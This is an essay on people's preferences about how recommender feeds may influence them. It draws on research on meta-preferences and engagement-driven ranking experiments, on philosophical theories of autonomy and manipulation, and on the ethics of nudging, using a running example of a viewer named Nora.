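# Respecting users' preferences about how they are allowed to be influenced

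## What it is to have preferences about being influenced

People have preferences about how others may influence them, as well as about what they watch, read and buy. A shopper can like a coat and still resent the trick a salesman used to sell it. Recommender systems now select much of what people see, including their feeds on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. This software personalizes what it shows by predicting how each user will respond, then choosing and ordering items for her. To do this it has to learn about her, and it may change her in the process.

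*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for a new field to study how preferences change. It defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking for something. Researchers can't observe such a process directly, so they infer preferences from people's choices, as economists do ("revealed" preferences), or ask people what they prefer ("stated" preferences). Both methods can mislead, since a choice depends on the options available and an answer depends on how the question was worded. Platforms rely heavily on revealed preferences. The paper reports that the industry has largely moved away from users' own ratings, which predict behaviour less well.

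### Three things a viewer may want

Suppose Nora opens a short-video app most evenings and ends up watching celebrity gossip. When the app offers her a gossip clip and a cookery clip, she picks the gossip. This is a first-order preference, which is a preference for one thing over another.

She also wishes she did not enjoy gossip. This wish is a second-order preference, a preference about her own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous, and some writers now call such a preference a "meta-preference". Franklin and colleagues give a more serious example, people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not.

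Nora would also mind if the company that runs the app slipped experimental clips into her feed, without telling her, to find out which of them might give her a new habit. This is a preference about influence, meaning a preference about how, how much and how openly others may shape her choices or tastes. It doesn't follow from her views on gossip. She could object to the experiments while being content with her tastes, or want to be rid of gossip and have no opinion about the experiments.

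Some evidence suggests that what people choose differs from what they would like to choose. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders that targeted either a person's actual preferences or her ideal ones, and tested them in a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people. The recommenders that targeted ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and thought their time was better spent. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also clearly distinguished news that attracts engagement from news that an ideal feed would put first. Some of their reasoning was about what other people ought to see, so not all of it expressed second-order preferences in Nora's sense.

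Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. They add that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of life rather than in calm reflection. If Nora loves gossip and only faintly disapproves of it, an app that took it away would serve her badly.

### Guilty pleasures and their companions

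Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, cross the two levels. A person likes or dislikes something, and she likes or dislikes the fact that she does. That yields four combinations, which Nora's viewing can illustrate:

| | She likes the clips | She dislikes the clips |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad of that | Righteous pleasure: she enjoys history documentaries and is pleased that she does | Righteous hatred: she can't stand pranks on strangers and wouldn't want to enjoy them |
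| She wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure: she enjoys gossip and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: exercise videos bore her and she wishes they didn't |

A record of Nora's viewing doesn't show whether she welcomes a change in her taste. Ten minutes of gossip and ten minutes of history look much the same in it. This is why Ashton and Franklin think that causal analysis cannot distinguish a welcome shift in taste from an unwelcome one, and that somebody has to find out what the user thinks of the shift.

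The table describes Nora now and doesn't show which tastes she wants to have next year. Ashton and Franklin call preferences about one's future preferences "conative". (Franklin and colleagues use the same word more widely, for any mental state that aims to bring something about rather than describe it.) In Ashton and Franklin's example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. They admit that conative preferences differ only slightly from ordinary meta-preferences. Still, someone with a guilty pleasure need not want to lose it; Nora, for example, may disapprove of her gossip habit but intend to keep it.

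When Nora has preferences about her future tastes, a recommender can go against them in two ways. It can change her tastes in ways she doesn't want, or keep them the same when she wants them to change. A feed that keeps showing her gossip because she keeps watching it will do the second, even if nobody planned it.

Second-order preferences tend to be steadier than first-order ones. A burger bar on the corner changes what a person wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. This steadiness offers only limited protection. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could target second-order preferences themselves, and the resulting change in taste would then look legitimate.

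Their remaining category is the "preference-change preference", a preference about what causes one's tastes to change. Most people welcome self-development, in which they change by seeking out knowledge or experience. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as deliberate change by an outside party without the target's permission. They agree with the philosophers who hold that manipulation need not be secret, so Nora could know exactly how a feed influences her and still be manipulated. If they are right, disclosure alone cannot resolve her complaint. Franklin and colleagues do treat secrecy as a separate concern. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Ben Colburn that when the cause of a person's preference is hidden, she cannot correctly understand why she has it, which interferes with her autonomy.

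*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also considers how much a system influences someone. Its "bounded influence" limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences over a given period, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. The right comparison varies; for teaching software, it might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran regard preference change as natural but worry about large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially those that leave a person worse off. They also ask for "reflective endorsement", meaning that the person should approve of how her preferences changed when she looks back with the ones she ended up with. A feed that made Nora glad of whatever it had done to her would pass that test, which is a good reason to want the bound as well. Kanwal and Tran call both bounded influence and reflective endorsement meta-preferences, so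 the term now covers attitudes to one's own tastes and to other people's methods.

### A welcome taste with an unwelcome cause

A person can approve of a taste but object to how it arose, or the reverse. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that could easily lead to this. A language model read the titles of videos a person had watched and wrote a short description of her interests. For each interest, it then proposed three "creative and exploratory" ones that were related but new. With each request, the system drew one existing and one exploratory interest at random, found matching videos, and passed them to the ordinary ranking stage, so that they reached the viewer as part of her normal feed.

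The trial ran for over thirty days on a video platform with billions of users. The number of topics that people engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of people with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. These are tiny increases across a very large population. The ranking stage showed the exploratory videos about 41% less often than those matched to existing interests, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues describe the result as turning chance discovery into sustained, long-term interests.

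Suppose such a system gives Nora a love of boat restoration. She had been hoping for something better than gossip, so her conative preferences are satisfied, and she may be delighted. She may also object that the company looked for a new interest to give her without telling her. The engineers did restrict their training examples to people who had consented to that use of their data. But people who let a company train a model on their viewing history haven't thereby agreed to acquire a hobby. The team lists letting users refine the descriptions themselves as future work.

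The reverse can happen without an algorithm. Nora asks a friend for a good chess channel, knowingly subscribes, and six months later is playing until two every morning. She wishes she didn't have the taste for chess, but she doesn't object to how she acquired it. So a designer who learns that users are happy with their new interests still doesn't know whether they accept the method.

### The personalization loop

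An evening of Nora's viewing passes through five stages, and she might want something different at each.

The app begins by recording what Nora does, and likes and comments are only part of that record. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy point out in their guide to feed algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so it can measure how long the viewer was willing to watch each one. Arvind Narayanan calculates in the Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that a user who spends an hour a day on a platform for four years, skipping half of its twenty-second videos, gives it data on over half a million videos. Nora might at least want to be told that the app takes account of how long she watches. According to *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for authoring one's own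 feed, some users don't know that an algorithm curates what they see, while others deliberately change their behaviour to steer it.

The system uses the record to build an inferred profile, which contains what it has concluded about Nora rather than what she told it. The profile is often an "embedding", a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents her as a point in a space, near the posts she is likely to engage with. The numbers have no labels such as "gossip", but they can capture traits that nobody asked about. Narayanan recounts how Netflix users complained that the service matched its thumbnails to their race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for race, which is consistent with the complaint because viewing history can stand in for race. Nora may want to see the profile and have a say in it. Ashton and Franklin imagine a system that tells a user it has inferred that she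 likes 1970s musicals and lets her answer that her interest was a one-off.

The system then ranks videos. It narrows an enormous stock to a set of candidates, scores each by the response it predicts, puts them in order, and adjusts the order for variety, advertising and other business aims. Narayanan reduces the prediction to one question: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" Platforms can measure engagement after every clip, so they use it as a proxy for what people would say they find interesting. Nora could reasonably want a say in whether engagement is the target.

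She might also want to know about exploration, which means mixing in unfamiliar items to see how a user reacts. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, explains that exploration lets a platform learn things about users that they may not know themselves. Narayanan adds that it may lead them to acquire new interests. Feeds normally do a mild form of the hidden testing that Nora objects to.

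Nora then responds, usually by swiping to the next post. According to Narayanan's figures, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. These low rates are a reason to doubt that recommendation systems steer each person precisely.

Finally, Nora's response updates her profile and may also change her preferences. Behaviour and preference cause each other, so a month of watching gossip can strengthen the taste for it. Ashton and Franklin note that it then becomes hard to say why predictions improve. The software may be modelling its users more accurately, the users may have changed on their own, or the software may have trained them into habits that raise its score. Nora would want a way to reverse these changes, but the company can only delete her profile, not the taste she has acquired.

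Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed the whole loop on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform had twenty-eight celebrities record short clips that urged viewers to go to bed. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to a group whose feeds favoured these clips between one and five in the morning. For them, the ranking formula became

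score = f(user, video, context) + b

where f is the usual personalized score and b a small fixed bonus that applied only to the reminders. The bonus switched off once a user had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the favoured group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the others.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had underestimated how much some users wanted celebrity content, and that it supplied more once the reminders revealed this. The effect is large for at most one boosted clip per person, and it would be good to see it replicated. Luo and colleagues also assume that these users already had the interest, but an interest that grew after the feed began showing them more of this content could produce similar viewing figures.

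If Nora had been awake at two, she might have received a kind reminder to sleep and, in the following weeks, more gossip. The platform publicly described the campaign as social responsibility but used it internally as an experiment, so a notice about the campaign would not have told her what she cared about. Ending the bonus didn't restore her old feed, because the system had already learned from her response.

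### From silent adaptation to manual adjustment

Feeds do not have to work this way. Researchers on interfaces have long classified personalization by who initiates it. *AnAmeter* (2009), a paper on evaluating personalized interfaces, calls a system "adaptive" if it starts the change itself and "adaptable" if the user requests it. *Citizen-Led Personalization of User Interfaces* (2024) makes much the same distinction and notes that adaptation by the system saves people work but leaves them without complete control and raises privacy concerns.

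Whether the user is told about the change is a separate question, and it may matter more to Nora. In silent adaptation, the system personalizes from observed behaviour without asking the user or announcing it. In manual adjustment, the user sets the personalization directly, with a switch, a slider, a list or a written instruction. Many designs fall between the two. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) observes that many systems combine them, so that users may have a say in the adjustments that the adaptive part is considering. Nora's app could label a clip as an experiment, tell her that she has been watching a lot of gossip and offer to show less, or even ask her consent before it recommends something likely to shift her tastes.

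Even the manual end involves some influence. People often form a preference only when someone asks for it, and Kanwal and Tran call the asking itself an intervention. They cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. Similarly, Nora could well set a slider marked "less junk" differently from one marked "less celebrity news", even if both controlled exactly the same clips.

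## Why these preferences matter for autonomy, and why some philosophers doubt it

Nora's dislike of secret experiments could be a mere taste, like a dislike of a background colour. The argument for giving it more weight starts from autonomy, which means roughly a person's government of her own life:

1. Respecting a person includes respecting her authority to run her own life, as long as she does not wrong others.
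2. Running her own life includes having a say in which desires she acts on and which ones she acquires, as well as getting what she already wants.
3. Other people can take that say away from her by the way they influence her, even when she likes the result.
4. Her preferences about influence show how she wants to keep that say or share it.
5. So anyone who sets out to influence her has a reason to follow those preferences, though other reasons may outweigh it.

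Rival moral theories support the starting point. According to *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Kantians object that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. Welfarists, who care about how well lives go, object that it replaces the choices of someone who knows her own life with those of outsiders who know less. The welfarist objection weakens when the outsider knows more. For example, a company with four years of Nora's viewing history might predict better than she can that she would love boat restoration, which would leave only the Kantian objection.

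*Constructing the Inner Citadel*, John Christman's survey of the field, distinguishes two senses of "autonomy": the psychological condition of governing oneself, and a right that others not undermine that condition. A brainwasher violates the right by damaging his victim's ability to evaluate her own desires. But it seems possible to violate the right without doing any damage. If the app slips Nora a clip designed to start a habit and no habit forms, she governs herself as well as before, yet she has grounds for complaint.

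Philosophers disagree most about what makes a desire a person's own, and their answers differ in the following case. A year ago, Nora wished she did not enjoy gossip. Since then, her feed has shown her many clips of cheerful presenters defending gossip as a way of caring about other people, because viewers like her watch those clips to the end. It has shown her almost nobody who disagrees. She now watches more gossip than before and thinks well of the habit, though nobody at the company that runs the feed planned this.

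### Frankfurt on the desires a person wants to act on

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) explains autonomy by how a person's desires fit together. Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will* alongside his own critique. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. She may want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel the craving for a drug to understand his patients, but does not want to take it. Someone has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. He thinks that nobody counts as a person without such volitions.

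Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. The craving that defeats him is literally his own, but he has sided against it. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires wins; he may reason about how to get the drug, but never about whether to want it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this man takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, but that his will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he didn't want it to.

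A year ago Nora was a mild version of the unwilling addict. By serving her more gossip, the feed strengthened a desire she had sided against, so in one clear sense it worked against her. Today she is closer to the willing addict. What she watches agrees with what she wants to want, and on Frankfurt's theory it doesn't matter how the agreement came about. He accepts this consequence and sees nothing incoherent in someone else being responsible for a person's having free will. But he adds that a person can feel a lack of freedom when she realizes her will matches her volitions only by "happy chance" and not through her own doing. Nora might feel this if she learned what the feed had done. If she learned of it and didn't mind, there would be no further ground for complaint on Frankfurt's theory.

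Watson thinks this leaves something out. The citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* are conditioned to be content, and Watson asks in his introduction to the collection whether they, too, might have effective second-order volitions. He concludes that brainwashing and indoctrination need to be treated differently from compulsive desires.

### Dworkin and Christman on how a desire arose

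Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, holds that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process of identifying meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, a thesis that criticizes Dworkin, sets out his theory as two conditions. "Authenticity" requires that a person identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. "Procedural independence" requires that no influence make that identification "in some way alien to the individual".

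Nora's new approval of gossip looks doubtful by this standard, since the feed influenced the very reflection that produced it. But it is hard to say which influences make reflection alien. A friend who defended gossip over dinner would also have influenced her. One plausible difference is that Nora could have argued with the friend and would have known whose opinion she was hearing, while the feed showed her fewer opposing arguments without her noticing. Dworkin's wording leaves much room for such judgements. Vice argues that some people meet both of his conditions and are still not autonomous.

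Procedural independence also doesn't cover all of Nora's complaint, because it protects how she reflects on a taste but not how she acquired it. Suppose a system like the one Google tested gave her a love of boat restoration without telling her. If she then took her time to think the hobby over and embraced it, she would meet both of Dworkin's conditions, and her objection to the method would fall outside the theory.

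Christman makes the origin of a desire central. His main condition, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Christman also requires that her lack of resistance not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception. This theory comes closest to giving preferences about influence a role of their own. If Nora would have resisted a covert attempt to give her a hobby, she isn't autonomous with respect to that hobby, but another viewer who finds such attempts fun may be, even after acquiring it in the same way.

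The hypothetical part of the test is hard to apply. What Nora would have said depends on when someone explained the process to her, in what words and in what mood. The test is also easy to pass, since people put up with much that they don't like.

In the gossip case, the answer depends on whether we ask Nora before or after the feed changed her standards. A year ago, a full account of what the feed was going to do would have appalled her. Today she might read the same account and decide that the feed did her a favour. Christman can reject her present verdict if the missing counterarguments inhibited her reflection. If the feed changed her standards but left her ability to reflect intact, she seems to pass Christman's test. Her earlier verdict deserves consideration because the feed had not yet altered her standards, but if that verdict always prevailed, Nora could never change her mind about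 anything.

### Watson's question about authority

Even if nobody has interfered with Nora's second-order desires, why should they outrank her desire to watch gossip? Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, points out that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. If we appeal to a third-order desire to settle the conflict, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

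Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on her work doesn't need to ask whether she wants to want to want it. Watson found this arbitrary. He added that if commitment gives a desire its authority, people could commit themselves directly to courses of action, and the higher orders would be unnecessary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Peeters thinks Frankfurt's later attempts stop the regress but fail to explain what makes someone a person.

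Watson instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when her actions flow from these values. Her values have authority because she cannot step back from all of them at once and can criticize some only from the standpoint of others. On this view, Nora first asks what is worth doing with her evening, and only afterwards, if at all, asks which of her desires she would like to act on.

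The argument from autonomy still holds after this change, but it supports fewer preferences. Nora's preference about influence carries weight when it expresses something she values, such as making up her own mind. A passing irritation with the app carries much less. Her disapproval of gossip may not express her values either. Watson describes people with a puritan upbringing who feel guilty about sexual pleasure but judge it worthwhile. If Nora's wish not to enjoy gossip is likewise left over from her upbringing, and she judges the pleasure worthwhile, an app that enforced the wish would go against her judgement.

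*Free Agency* also describes desires that influence a person's evaluations only while those desires last. At two in the morning, Nora might sincerely say that another gossip clip is worth watching, then deny it at breakfast. A designer who wants to know what she values therefore has to think about when to ask.

Other philosophers doubt that an unwanted trait is foreign to the person who has it. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, argue that people can fall short of who they want to be because of traits that are still their own. Nora's fondness for gossip may be as much a part of her as her regret about it. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* presents the more radical objection that autonomy consists in acting from one's substantive commitments, and that no procedure of rational reflection produces it. A mother could act autonomously out of devotion to her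 children even if she had never examined that devotion. If this is correct, a company that wants to respect Nora should pay attention to what she cares about, and treat her answers to a questionnaire about her desires as only one clue to that.

### When the feed has manufactured the approval

Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced those desires too. He proposes that autonomy requires authentic values, which must have formed without coercion or manipulation. Watson's appeal to values has the same problem, because a feed can shape what Nora values as well as what she wants. Watson admits in a footnote to *Free Will* that his theory shares this weakness with Frankfurt's.

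*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two ways that philosophers who explain autonomy by second-order desires have responded to the regress. Structural theories, such as those of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, concern how a person's attitudes fit together. Procedural theories, such as those of Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele, concern how she came to hold them. Nora might have a psychological twin who holds exactly her present opinion of gossip, with the same confidence, but who reached it through years of argument with her friends. A purely structural theory has to count the two women as equally autonomous, because any difference in their autonomy could only come from their histories.

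Historical theories have a problem too, because everyone's standards are shaped by outside influences. Parents, schools and friends shaped Nora's long before any feed did, and a theory that required an unshaped self would count nobody as autonomous. A more modest test accepts an influence if it leaves the person able to notice it, hear the case against it and change her mind. Nora's feed does badly on this test because it showed her so little of the opposing case. Many parents would do badly too, so the test is better for comparing influences than for deciding which to permit or forbid.

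The feed helped to produce Nora's present approval, so better evidence of whether it respected her comes from what she said before the change and from the opinions of similar people who have not used the feed.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Influence that takes away a person's say is usually called "manipulation", and philosophers dispute whether it has to be secret. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Brown (2025) retells one of their examples in *Recommended Selves*. A leaked Facebook strategy document described how the company could work out from posts, pictures and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Advertisements could then reach them while they felt insecure. A teenager who sees such an advertisement doesn't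 know that she was shown it because she felt low, so she can't take that into account when she decides whether to buy.

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar explicitly deny that manipulation must be covert, although Brown cites them for that view. Ashton and Franklin side with them. Benn and Lazar hold that influence is manipulative if it undermines someone's power to make decisions in order to change her behaviour, for instance by preying on her emotions, momentary whims or cognitive biases. A casino that removes the clocks from its gaming rooms does this by concealment. But many human weaknesses persist after people learn about them. Nora may know that autoplay exploits her reluctance to stop, and still go on watching.

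The two definitions have different consequences for disclosure. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling Nora about an influence can end the manipulation, but a general notice that the app "personalizes content" probably won't. She would need to know in time which of her weaknesses the app was exploiting. If she knew this and the influence still worked, Susser and his co-authors would have to describe what was wrong with it as something other than manipulation.

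If Benn and Lazar are right, the company also has to stop exploiting the weakness or give Nora an effective way to resist. They still value openness, and they object to persuasion that works only because it conceals some fact, for example that the company is advertising the same product to someone else with a conflicting message.

A third definition puts the fault in the influencer's attitude. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence, whether or not it is hidden. The manipulator doesn't care whether his influence helps people see reasons for doing what he wants. A company that ranks videos purely by predicted engagement seems to fit this description, even if it publishes its formula. Much ordinary advertising would fit too, which some readers will take as a sign that the definition is too broad.

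Benn and Lazar also question how much is at stake for any one person. They think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leaves its target much worse off, and they find that targeted advertising usually has small effects on individuals. They say it is hard to get very upset about people spending more time on screens than they think they should, though they make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has changed.

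Their greater worry is "stochastic manipulation", in which an influence is unlikely to sway any particular person but reliably shifts a large group by a few percentage points. This gives a few people power over whole populations. Individual preferences offer poor protection against it, because each of a million users might reasonably accept a slight influence that all of them together would have good reason to refuse.

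### How a feed can frustrate and inform

Brown thinks recommender systems both strengthen and weaken authenticity. By authenticity he means, in particular, self-understanding and "volitional alignment", in which a person acts on desires that she reflectively endorses.

He argues that feeds damage alignment because they rely on behaviour, and a viewing record like Nora's shows little about second-order desires. Someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may think it's a waste of time, or may have looked away because her husband was talking to her.

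Brown cites an experiment as evidence that people use these products more than they would choose to. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let participants set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people want to limit how much they watch, but it doesn't show what they would rather watch or how they would like a feed to influence them.

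Brown thinks a feed can benefit people by prompting them to ask questions about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle has objected that people who rely on algorithms to learn their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House took the recommendations as a reason to ask a question that only she could answer, rather than simply deferring to them.

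The same process can mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, but the system was responding mainly to the neighbourhood where she lives. Brown therefore wants explanations that specify what "users like you" means, so that Farah can tell whether she was grouped with other users because of her behaviour or her address.

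House's case also counts against a rule that feeds should do only what their users have asked, because she would probably never have requested the playlist. Brown recognizes that giving users more control could prevent such discoveries, and suggests that a system might tell people which groups their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more of that content. Not everyone would welcome this question, especially on a shared screen. The argument for this benefit also relies on one journalist's story and some invented cases, so it is unclear how often feeds help people in this way.

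### Missing, mistaken and conflicting preferences

Many people have never thought about how a feed may influence them, so they have no preference to respect. Their silence is not consent, and they still have a right not to have others undermine their judgement. Christman's hypothetical test offers some guidance, since a designer can ask what these people would resist if they knew how the feed influenced them. But the designer has to guess the answer, and will be tempted to pick a convenient one. Christman also takes up the worry, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, that theories built on self-reflection assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

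Ill-informed preferences raise a similar problem. Nora might accept personalization only because she mistakenly thinks the app counts her likes and ignores how long she watches. One remedy is to follow the preferences she would have with full information and time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues object that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, so whoever chooses them has already decided which of Nora's possible preferences count. It is safer to give her the missing facts and ask again than to infer what an ideal version of her would want and act on that.

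Preferences about influence can also conflict. Nora may want the app to surprise her and also want it never to experiment on her, but it can hardly find good surprises without trying things out. Frankfurt thought that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires may have no second-order volition. Watson regards some unresolved tension as a normal part of having values. Franklin and colleagues report that people often settle such conflicts inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and how the issue is presented. The honest course is to show Nora the conflict, let her choose, and prefer changes she can reverse.

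The hardest case is a request for influence without notice. Suppose Nora asks the app to wean her off gossip over the next three months without telling her when it is doing so, because she would resist if she noticed. Dworkin would not rule this out, since he allowed that an autonomous person might even choose to live at the command of others. By Ashton and Franklin's definition, the app would not manipulate her, because it has her permission. Under the hidden-influence definition, it is unclear whether the app would manipulate her, because she knows about the plan but not its individual steps. Under Benn and Lazar's definition, the means matter. Offering her more cookery clips seems harmless, but playing on a fear of seeming stupid would prey on a weakness, even though she had asked for help.

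Such a request seems valid if Nora chose the goal herself, understood what kind of influence she was allowing and can stop it at any time. She does not need to know every detail in advance. Ashton and Franklin point to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content beforehand without predicting how it will affect them. Nora should also be able to find out afterwards what the app did. Accepting the terms of service does not count as such a request. Benn and Lazar argue that people cannot give morally effective consent to online profiling when their only real alternative is to stay off the internet.

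## Open and hidden nudges

Schools, employers and governments also steer people, usually by simpler means than a feed. In their book *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend that such institutions do so deliberately. A nudge changes how a choice is arranged or worded so that people tend to choose differently, without removing any option or changing its price much. Their standard example is a cafeteria. Students tend to take food placed early in the line and at eye level, so a manager who puts the fruit there can expect them to eat more of it, though the cream cake is still on sale. Another common nudge is the default, which is what happens if a person chooses nothing. For example, an employer can enrol every new worker in a pension plan and let those who object opt out.

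The debate about nudges bears on Nora's case in two ways. Thaler and Sunstein proposed a test of whether an influence has done someone good, and their critics have shown problems with it. Researchers have also run experiments on whether a nudge still works after people are told about it.

### Whose judgement counts

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objects that this phrase can mean two very different things. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) illustrates one meaning with a story from *Nudge*. Thaler noticed that his dinner guests were filling up on cashew nuts, so he took the bowl away, and they thanked him. They had already wanted to stop while they were eating.

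Sugden contrasts them with a man he calls Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and believes he eats sensibly. A nudge towards vegetables might save Bill from a heart attack, but it doesn't serve any judgement he has made. Anyone who claims it does has to appeal to the judgement of an imaginary Bill with complete information, full attention and perfect self-control. Sugden thinks nudging Bill is ordinary paternalism, and that *Nudge* gets much of its appeal by moving between cases like the guests' and cases like Bill's without distinguishing them.

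He also suspects that few people resemble the guests. Suppose Jane is healthy but seriously overweight, and usually takes the cake although she knows what dieticians advise. She might say that she can't resist it, but she might just as well say that sweet food gives her great pleasure and old age doesn't appeal to her, that she will eat better in a few years, or that her fat grandparents lived to be very old. An expert could find a mistake in each of these answers, but Jane admits to a mistake only if she says she can't resist.

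Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that the standard was meant to constrain paternalism, not to avoid it. He compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which has better information about the roads than the driver but lets her choose the destination. Many nudges fit this description. For example, Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so he is glad that his doctor sends him text reminders. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet help him to quit.

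Sunstein concedes that other cases are harder. Suppose Mary would prefer whichever health plan she is put in by default, whether it is the cheap "Bronze" plan or the more expensive "Gold" one. She would judge herself better off either way, so the designer can't use her judgement to choose between the two defaults. Sunstein says the designer must then investigate Mary's welfare directly, or find out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. The designer can still use her judgement to rule out any plan that she would end up disliking.

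In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) doubts that there is a settled later judgement to consult. He takes up another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Shortly before the operation, Thomas looks at a website that stresses the risks, and he may then wish he had refused. The doctor changed the context in which Thomas was judging, rather than replacing one stable preference with another, and the website changed that context again.

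They also disagree about how many people admit to weak self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that the question was very easy to say yes to, because it covered problems of any size in any part of life. It also began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a time. The button locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. Over a year that could amount to nearly 6% of users if nobody pressed it twice, so the figure doesn't clearly favour either side.

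Nora's approval of gossip resembles Mary's liking for whichever plan she has, because the feed helped produce that approval. Sunstein's standard also concerns only the outcome, so it leaves out any objection Nora has to how she acquired a taste.

### Announcing a nudge and making it visible

Thaler and Sunstein do have a rule about method, the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under it, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to publicly defend to its citizens. The cafeteria manager easily satisfies the principle, since she can explain that she wants students to eat well. But Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the manipulation of choice*, argue that a nudge can satisfy it and still be unacceptable.

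*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) gives the example of a hypothetical government that tries to reduce obesity by inserting pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to notice them. The government announces the policy beforehand and defends it openly. Thaler and Sunstein still object, because viewers cannot see the pictures and so cannot monitor what the government does with them. For instance, the government could insert advertisements for itself before the next election.

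Bovens therefore separates two kinds of openness. "Type interference transparency" means announcing that one uses a certain kind of technique. The cafeteria could do this by writing to parents that it arranges food to improve students' diets. "Token interference transparency" means letting people recognize each instance of the technique. The cafeteria could do this by putting up a billboard beside the line to point out that the healthier snacks come first and explain why.

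Bovens doesn't insist on the billboard, since he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark". He asks only that a watchful person be able to identify each instance. A student who looks carefully at the counter can see that the fruit comes first, work out why, and complain if she thinks the school has gone too far. Bovens wants this protection especially for minorities, who may have to live with nudges that a majority voted for. In *Power to nudge*, Schmidt describes the wider political worry behind this protection. Critics fear that citizens cannot properly control a government whose influence is so inconspicuous.

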